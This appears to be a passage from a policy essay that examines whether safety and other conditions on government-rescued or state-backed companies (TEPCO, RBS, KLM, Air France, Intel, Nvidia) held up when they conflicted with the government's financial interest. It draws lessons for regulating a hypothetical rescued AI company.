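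Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson, two economists, found a more encouraging pattern under the Clean Water Act, which limits what facilities discharge into rivers and lakes. They followed 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states from 1997 to 2016. According to the KU Institute for Policy & Social Research's summary, *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, government-owned facilities committed fewer violations after regulators took enforcement action against them, while the same action had no significant effect on private facilities.

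Earnhart and Jacobson also found that city sewage plants committed more discharge violations than private facilities and faced enforcement action more often. Other government-owned facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, received less attention from regulators than private ones. They also committed fewer discharge violations, which may explain the difference.

The two studies reach different conclusions about how well public hospitals and power plants comply with pollution rules, perhaps because they cover different kinds of pollution. Their findings on enforcement don't conflict, since one mainly measures how often regulators punish public facilities and the other measures what happens afterward. If regulators fine public facilities less often than private ones, and public facilities respond more strongly when regulators act, then lenient regulators are giving up some of their most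 effective enforcement. Earnhart and Jacobson's findings suggest that managers may respond for reasons other than money, such as pressure from the institutions they answer to. Publishing a rescued AI company's violations might therefore change the company's behavior even without a large fine.

### A city's utility and a rescued company

These studies cover facilities that governments run to provide a service. A rescued AI company would still compete for customers and would probably have private shareholders who wanted a profit. GM could raise its prices or borrow from investors to pay for safer cars, while a city water department might have to wait for the next budget. The higher violation rates at public utilities are therefore weak evidence about how a rescued company would behave.

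The reasons for lenient enforcement apply better to a rescued AI company. A regulator would hesitate to shut down a company that the government had just spent billions to save. The company would have allies in the legislature, and officials might regard its managers as partners in a national project. Private shareholders would also press for leniency if they wanted fewer restrictions, whereas a city's water customers have a personal interest in safety because they drink the water.

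A government that considered all its income together would have less reason to go easy on fines than on limits on release. Suppose it owns 40% of an AI company and fines the company $1 billion. Its stake loses about $400 million in value, but it collects the whole fine, so it gains about $600 million at the other shareholders' expense. If the regulator instead delays a model and the company loses $1 billion, the government loses the same $400 million and collects nothing.

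The officials who manage the shares might not see it that way, because the fine would go into the general budget while the loss appeared in their own accounts. A fine also does not stop anyone from using a dangerous model. If regulators relied on fines because they were easier on the budget, they would give up the more protective measure of stopping the model's use.

### TEPCO and the ban at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

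Japan offers a closer parallel, because the state wanted to recover a very large sum from a company while a safety regulator was blocking the company's main source of new profit. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) could not pay for the damage after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 caused meltdowns in three reactors at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. In July 2012, a state-backed fund invested ¥1 trillion in the company and took just over half of the voting rights. The state also advanced trillions of yen to compensate victims, which TEPCO and other nuclear operators were to repay over decades.

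Under a 2016 plan, the government meant to cover about ¥4 trillion of cleanup costs from the profit on selling the fund's shares. The fund's holding could convert into about 3.3 billion ordinary shares, so it had to sell them at around ¥1,500 each to raise ¥5 trillion, enough to recover the original investment and make that profit. The shares traded at a few hundred yen for most of the next decade.

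TEPCO's recovery depended heavily on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a seven-reactor plant on Japan's west coast that is the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity. TEPCO's first business plan under state control assumed that reactors there would begin to restart in April 2013. By common estimates, each restarted reactor would add roughly ¥100 billion to yearly profit because TEPCO would buy less gas and coal.

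The plant's regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, approved the safety design of two reactors in December 2017. It later discovered serious security failures: a worker had entered the central control room in September 2020 with a colleague's identity card, and equipment meant to detect intruders had been out of order without adequate backup. On April 14, 2021, the authority barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, so the company could not load the reactors and operate them.

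The ban lasted 32 months despite open political pressure. In August 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy prices, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida said he wanted seven more reactors, including two at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, running from the following summer. The authority nevertheless kept the ban in May 2023 because TEPCO still fell short on 4 of the 27 points inspectors were checking. It lifted the ban on December 27, 2023, after further inspections.

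At ¥100 billion a year, 32 months without one reactor would have cost TEPCO almost ¥270 billion. The real cost of the ban was probably much lower, because TEPCO also needed the political consent of Niigata, the prefecture where the plant stands, and the governor did not give it until November 2025. TEPCO restarted its first reactor there, Unit 6, on January 21, 2026, more than two years after the ban had ended. If the authority had lifted the ban a year earlier, TEPCO might have earned nothing extra. Officials who wanted the money therefore had less reason to fight the regulator than the size of the repayment plan suggests.

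The authority's independence also helped the ban stand. Its five commissioners serve fixed terms, need parliament's approval, and do not report to the industry ministry, which oversees TEPCO's recovery. Before 2011, the nuclear safety agency was part of that ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry into the Fukushima disaster found that the old regulators had served the industry's interests instead of public safety. Regulators were thus more lenient with TEPCO when it was private than when the state controlled it, which suggests that the regulator's independence mattered more than the company's ownership.

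Fukushima also made leniency politically dangerous. The Japanese public knew what a nuclear accident could do, and TEPCO was responsible for the last one. The authority had already examined whether TEPCO was fit to run a nuclear plant, a step it had not taken with other utilities in the same way. The security failures were also easy to explain to the public. An AI regulator that blocked a model because of an ambiguous test result, before any comparable disaster, would have a harder time defending its decision.

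The Japanese government could also wait. It was not due to sell its shares soon, and it could lengthen TEPCO's repayment schedule or advance more money, as it did in December 2023 when it raised the limit on its support for compensation from ¥13.5 trillion to ¥15 trillion. Even if some electricity customers changed supplier, they had few ways to leave the grid, whereas an AI company's customers could leave much more easily.

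## What became of conditions in other rescues and government stakes

Japan's nuclear regulator could resist TEPCO partly because it had no part in the repayment plan. Many conditions have no such regulator to protect them, because they are in a contract or license that the government itself can change. Most of the conditions on the airline KLM, Intel and Nvidia were like this, but Royal Bank of Scotland needed the European Commission's consent to be released from its condition. At all four companies, a condition conflicted with getting money the government wanted. None of the conditions covered the safety of a product, though some of those at Intel and Nvidia protected national security.

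### Royal Bank of Scotland and Williams & Glyn

The British government put £45.5 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) during the financial crisis and became its majority owner. EU law restricts government aid that distorts competition, so the rescue needed approval from the European Commission, which owned no RBS shares. The Commission approved it in December 2009 on the condition that RBS sell several businesses. One was a group of about 300 branches, later called Williams & Glyn, with roughly 5% of Britain's small-business customers. RBS had until the end of 2013 to sell it.

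RBS sold the other businesses ahead of schedule, but not the Williams & Glyn branches. The Spanish bank Santander agreed to buy them in 2010 but pulled out two years later. RBS then tried to build a separate computer system so that Williams & Glyn could stand alone. In 2014 the Commission revised its terms, extending the deadline to the end of 2017 and also requiring RBS to sell its American bank, Citizens. By 2017 RBS had reportedly spent £1.8 billion on the attempt, according to IBTimes UK's *HM Treasury proposal could exempt RBS from its EU obligation*.

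That February the Treasury asked the Commission to drop the requirement for the sale. RBS would instead pay for measures to help smaller banks compete with it. The Treasury argued that this would work faster than a sale and strengthen several rivals instead of one. It also said the requirement was delaying the government's exit from RBS. In HM Treasury's *UK Government proposes new approach to boost banking competition*, a spokesperson called Williams & Glyn a problem that had "held back the sale of the taxpayers' stake". British officials also argued to the Commission that uncertainty over the branches made RBS less attractive to investors.

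The Commission did not accept the first offer. After the Commission and the Treasury consulted rival banks, the Treasury doubled the fund for persuading customers to leave RBS, from £175 million to £350 million. Another £425 million would go to rivals as grants. The total, including running costs, rose from £758 million to £833 million, according to the UK Government's *Agreement reached on RBS’ State aid will boost competition in business banking*.

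Approval depended on whether the new package was equivalent to the old condition. The sale was meant to take 5 percentage points of the small-business market and about £20 billion of assets from RBS, while the package was meant to move 3 points and no more than £5 billion. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2018/119* (2017) made up the difference by counting the customers RBS had already lost since 2011. This was generous, because a sale would have taken 5 points on top of those losses.

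The package also cost RBS less than continuing with the sale would have, although the European Commission pointed out that RBS had paid far more in total, including its failed attempts at a sale, than anyone had expected in 2009. RBS kept a business that had made an operating profit of £345 million in 2016. The government owned 71.2% of the shares and so indirectly bore about £590 million of the package's cost, a substantial sum that it was willing to pay to be rid of the condition.

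The switching money ran out in June 2021. Kristy Dorsey reported in the *Herald*, a Scottish newspaper, that 69,135 businesses had moved, against a target of 120,000. That number understates the effect if the businesses that moved were larger than expected, since the scheme paid more for larger customers. The Commission had judged 3 points highly likely, but measured by number of businesses, the scheme achieved only about 1.7.

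The government sold its next block of RBS shares in June 2018, nine months after the Commission's decision, for 271 pence each, a little over half the average price it had paid. As at General Motors, officials accepted a large loss to sell the government's stake, and their wish to sell was enough for them to seek release from a condition.

### KLM's costs and its pilots

In June 2020, when the pandemic had grounded most of KLM's aircraft, the Dutch government offered the airline a €1 billion loan and guarantees on €2.4 billion of bank loans. KLM used €942 million of the €3.4 billion total. The government also owned 5.9% of KLM and a larger stake in its parent company, Air France-KLM.

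KLM had to make lasting cuts of at least 15% to the costs it could control. Better-paid staff had to accept larger reductions in pay and benefits. The company could not pay dividends or share profits with employees while the package lasted. It also had to stop helping employees avoid tax by giving those who lived abroad free flights to work. The government appointed an economist, Jeroen Kremers, as "state agent" to monitor compliance and report publicly.

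Kremers could demand information and report breaches to ministers, but he could not impose penalties. His powers worked at first. In 2021 KLM's board presented figures that left out part of the required savings. When Kremers threatened to start the formal dispute procedure, the board confirmed the original commitment. He then hired aviation experts to check every financial figure the company gave him.

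In March 2022 KLM set aside the pay conditions without telling the government. In May it agreed to raises that Kremers told legislators would break the terms, as DutchNews.nl's *KLM pay rise for staff and pilots breaches coronavirus support terms* (2022) reported. The airline was short of staff, and passengers faced long lines at Schiphol airport. Kremers learned only in December that the board had decided to abandon the conditions. He later discovered that, within months of signing the rescue agreement, KLM had promised its unions a share of any 2022 profits, which the agreement forbade.

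Kremers (2023), in *Naleving van de voorwaarden van het steunpakket KLM*, his final report, listed what KLM had and had not done.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| No dividends | Met |
| Lower pay for the board and top managers | Met in 2022, but KLM paid out bonuses for 2019 too early |
| Pay restraint by lower-paid staff | Broadly met |
| Pay restraint by pilots | About 15% short in 2022 |
| Lasting cost cuts | €250 million short in 2023, rising to €475 million in 2025 |
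| No profit sharing for 2022 | Broken |
| End to helping staff avoid tax | Not done |

KLM disputed this, calling the report "a mixture of opinions and facts", according to Business Travel News Europe's *KLM hits back at Dutch regulators report on Covid support*. KLM had earlier pointed out that it had cut controllable costs by 30%, twice the requirement. Kremers agreed that KLM had easily met the target in 2021 and 2022, but found that too many of the savings were temporary.

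The finance minister, Sigrid Kaag, called the breaches unacceptable in May 2022 and said she was exploring ways to enforce the terms. She thought the banks complicated enforcement, because they had lent to KLM on the understanding that the state would support it. In early 2023, after another critical report, the cabinet responded to the breaches by pressing KLM to find private financing faster so that it could end the package. KLM ended the package on April 17, and most of the conditions lapsed that day.

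Two sets of legal advisers then told the cabinet that it had little chance of winning a case. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Minister van Financiën* (2023), a letter to parliament, gave their reasons. The contract ended the parties' obligations once KLM had repaid the loan. The state could not claim damages, because it had been repaid and had lost nothing. KLM had already paid out the raises, so nobody could undo them. Kremers had argued that the state could still pursue breaches from before the exit, and one adviser thought this defensible. The cabinet still decided that a case would not be worth the time and cost.

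The government's interest in repayment explains less here than it first seems to. Lower costs would have made KLM more valuable and its debts safer, which gave the government good reason to enforce these conditions, but it did not. Calling in the loan might have caused the default that the rescue was meant to prevent. The pilots who had to bear the cost of the condition could also stop the planes from flying, and KLM said that they would not cooperate with the summer schedule unless it shared its profits. The Scandinavian airline SAS risked a conflict with its pilots in 2022. A two-week strike cost it more than €140 million, but it emerged with a pilots' contract lasting five and a half years and substantial savings.

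The consultancy EY later evaluated the package for the government. Eelco Heinen, the new finance minister, accepted in his reply to EY's findings, *Brief van de Minister van Financiën* (2024), that the package had lacked adequate means of enforcement. KLM faced no financial penalty for a breach, some conditions were vague, and the state had considered enforcement only after the package had ended. In April 2026 Heinen objected to higher bonuses for KLM's managers. DutchNews.nl's *Finance minister says KLM boss pay boost is "inappropriate"* (2026) reported that he would raise the matter at the next shareholders' meeting, where the state's 5.9% stake gives him little power.

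Yet in 2022, while it was breaking the rescue agreement, KLM obeyed the conditions on about €2 billion in wage subsidies it had received from a general program run by the Dutch employee insurance agency. The program banned profit sharing for senior managers that year. KLM complied, but ignored the rescue agreement's ban for everyone else, and Kremers criticized it for complying selectively. KLM had not yet submitted its final claim for that year's subsidy, worth €134 million, so it could still lose money by breaking the program's rules. The ban for senior managers was also much easier to keep, because they were less able than pilots to ground the airline.

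### Air France's short flights

France lent Air France €3 billion in 2020 and guaranteed another €4 billion of bank loans. In return, the airline had to stop flying from Orly, one of Paris's two main airports, to cities less than two and a half hours away by train. The French state owned about 14% of Air France-KLM at the time and doubled its stake in 2021, so it stood to lose a little if the airline gave up profitable routes.

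Air France dropped its flights from Orly to Bordeaux, Lyon and Nantes as a condition of its French rescue aid. Rivals could have taken over the routes if the condition had applied only to Air France. Parliament prevented this in August 2021 with a climate law that applied the limit to every airline. The European Commission reviewed the law, and the government issued the detailed rules in May 2023, shortly after Air France-KLM had repaid the aid. The restriction therefore continued after the loan was repaid, although the rules ran for only three years at a time.

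The restriction was also narrow. It covered three routes and exempted passengers changing planes, which protected Air France's long-distance business at its main hub, Charles de Gaulle. A citizens' assembly had proposed a limit of four hours by train, which would have closed many more routes. The French case therefore supports putting a condition into a law that binds competitors, but it doesn't show that a government would do the same with a condition that was very costly to the company it had backed.

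### Intel's grants become shares

When the US Commerce Department took a stake in Intel in August 2025, it kept some of the conditions on the company's CHIPS Act grant and dropped others. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, describes both.

| Dropped | Kept |
|---|---|
| Factory milestones that Intel had to reach before each payment | Limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries |
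| The government's share of each project's cash flow above set levels | Limits on joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities |
| Workforce policies, except those required by law | A ban on spending the grant abroad or on dividends and buybacks |
| Most other restrictions | Limits on a takeover by prohibited foreign buyers |

Intel received the remaining $5.7 billion of its grant on August 27, without having to meet the later milestones. It certified that it had spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible work, about as much as the whole grant. But the milestones would probably have delayed the payment, because a month earlier Intel had announced that it would further slow construction of its Ohio factories. The deal also removed terms that might have let the government reclaim the $2.2 billion already paid. Intel said when it announced the deal that this would make the capital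 permanent.

The Commerce Department negotiated the deal, agreed to the waivers and received the shares. Unlike at RBS, where the Commission had to approve the change, no outside body had to approve this one. The security limits that survived come from the CHIPS Act, which the department couldn't repeal. If Intel breaches them, it may still have to repay some or all of the money. Intel must also keep meeting its obligations under Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military that supplied $3.2 billion of the government's $8.9 billion investment.

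The security limits may have remained in place because Congress had written them into law, or because officials wanted to keep them anyway, since they had justified the stake partly on national security grounds. The limits probably didn't burden Intel much either, because it was struggling to fill its American factories and had little reason to build new ones in China.

Officials seem to have exchanged one claim on Intel's success, profit sharing, for another, a 10% stake that has since risen greatly in value. The wish for a higher share price does not easily explain the end of profit sharing, because the stake would return only about ten cents for each dollar of cash flow the government gave up.

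The Intel deal also added a new restraint, a warrant that lets the government buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its contract chipmaking business. At a market price of $100, roughly where Intel traded in mid-2026, the warrant would be worth about $19 billion, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders, so they have a strong reason to want Intel to keep the business. An AI rescue could include a similar warrant that takes effect if the company releases a model without the required test. But the government would then profit from a breach, so someone else would have to decide whether one had occurred.

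### A share of Nvidia's sales to China

The US government restricted Nvidia's sales to China without rescuing the company or taking a stake in it. The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China because the chips could help China's military and AI developers. In April 2025 the government began to require a license for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In July the company announced that officials had assured it they would grant licenses.

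In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. He said he had asked for 20% and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had bargained him down. On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25%.

A revenue share gives a government a stronger reason to relax a rule than a modest stake does. If Nvidia earns $600 million in profit on $1 billion of extra sales, a 10% stake gains about $60 million in value. A 25% revenue share pays the government $250 million in cash, but nothing if officials refuse to license the sales.

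Still, the order of events suggests that money was not the only motive. Officials had promised the H20 licenses a month before the revenue share became public. They gave other reasons for the change, including that the H20 was out of date and that Chinese developers should depend on American technology. The arrangement also raised little at first. The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so a 15 percent share would have been about $7.5 million.

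The legal basis was weak. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law bars the government from charging fees for export licenses. In its August quarterly report, Nvidia told investors that officials expected at least 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. The companies with the clearest grounds to sue wanted to sell the chips, so they had little reason to challenge the deal.

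The government found a firmer basis in January 2026, when the Commerce Department changed its rules to let it approve H200 sales case by case. A day later, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips imported into the United States and then sent abroad. The new rules require a US laboratory to test the chips before they go to China, which makes them subject to the tariff. The rules also cap sales to China at half the volume the company sells to American customers and require checks against military use. In late February, Nvidia reported that officials had approved small quantities but that it had not yet earned any revenue from them.

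The department had replaced a near-ban with milder conditions, and the government would earn money each time a company met them. An AI company's safety conditions could weaken in the same way if the government took a percentage of sales from each model it approved, and officials could then present every approval as income for the public.

### Which conditions lasted

| Case | What the government stood to gain | Who could change the condition | What happened |
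|---|---|---|---|
| RBS: sell Williams & Glyn | An easier sale of its 71% stake | European Commission | A four-year extension, then a weaker substitute |
| KLM: cut costs and limit pay | Repayment and an end to its guarantees | Dutch government | No penalty for breaches, and most conditions ended on repayment |
| Air France: end some short flights | Repayment and a more valuable stake | French government, later parliament | Became a law for all airlines |
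| Intel: build factories, share profits, limit foreign ties | Almost 10% of Intel | Commerce Department, or Congress for limits set by law | Milestones and profit sharing ended, limits set by law stayed |
| Nvidia: no advanced chips for China without a license | 15%, later 25%, of sales | The president and the Commerce Department | Relaxed for one chip, then for a stronger one |

Conditions held up better when someone without a financial interest had to agree to any change. The Commission held RBS to its obligation for almost eight years and secured a larger package than the Treasury had first offered. Intel's statutory limits survived a deal that removed most of its contractual ones. At Intel and Nvidia, the same officials could both collect the money and relax the condition, and they relaxed it within months. An outside body can still give way, as the Commission did when it accepted a generous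 calculation of what counted as equivalent. By then the bank had tried for years to sell the branches, and the government wanted the matter settled.

Conditions that were cheap for the airlines also tended to last. KLM lost little by not paying dividends in years when it made no profit, and Air France gave up only three routes. The exception was the condition that KLM end free flights for staff who lived abroad. This would have saved the airline money, but KLM failed to do it for almost three years because the pilots had not agreed. Whether a condition held depended on how much the people who could block it stood to lose. At an AI company, those people might be a few senior researchers or a cloud provider, and their opposition could defeat a condition that looked cheap in the accounts.

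Making a breach public was not enough to enforce a condition. RBS's missed 2013 deadline was public knowledge, and Kremers described KLM's breaches in public reports while the government still had guarantees it could withdraw. Publicity led to angry debates in parliament, but the contract set no penalty and ministers feared the consequences of using the powers they had. By contrast, anyone could check a timetable to see whether Air France was still flying from Orly to Lyon, and that rule was backed by law. Safety conditions for an AI company would therefore need both an outsider who could publish its test results and a penalty that took effect without a minister's decision.

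These cases were included because a condition had come into conflict with money, so they cannot show how often governments give way. A fair estimate would need a list of every condition in a large set of rescues, including those that companies simply met. RBS alone met several. The UK Government reported no violations of the limits on the bank's conduct, and RBS completed four other sales. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list across companies and countries.

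The closest systematic evidence on enforcement comes from rescues of countries. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in crisis and can suspend payments if they break its conditions. In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004), the political scientist Randall Stone studied 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 and found that suspensions were shorter for those with closer ties to rich donors such as the United States and France, which hold large shares of IMF votes. An outside body may therefore enforce conditions less strictly when its most powerful members have an interest in leniency.

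Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura's *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (2014) found that American banks improved their capital ratios after receiving TARP money, but their overall risk of default rose. Regulators judge a bank partly by this ratio, which compares its shareholders' money with its assets, weighted by broad categories of risk. Within each category, the rescued banks moved toward riskier loans and securities, a shift the ratio does not measure. A contract that judged an AI company by a few narrow tests would have the same weakness.
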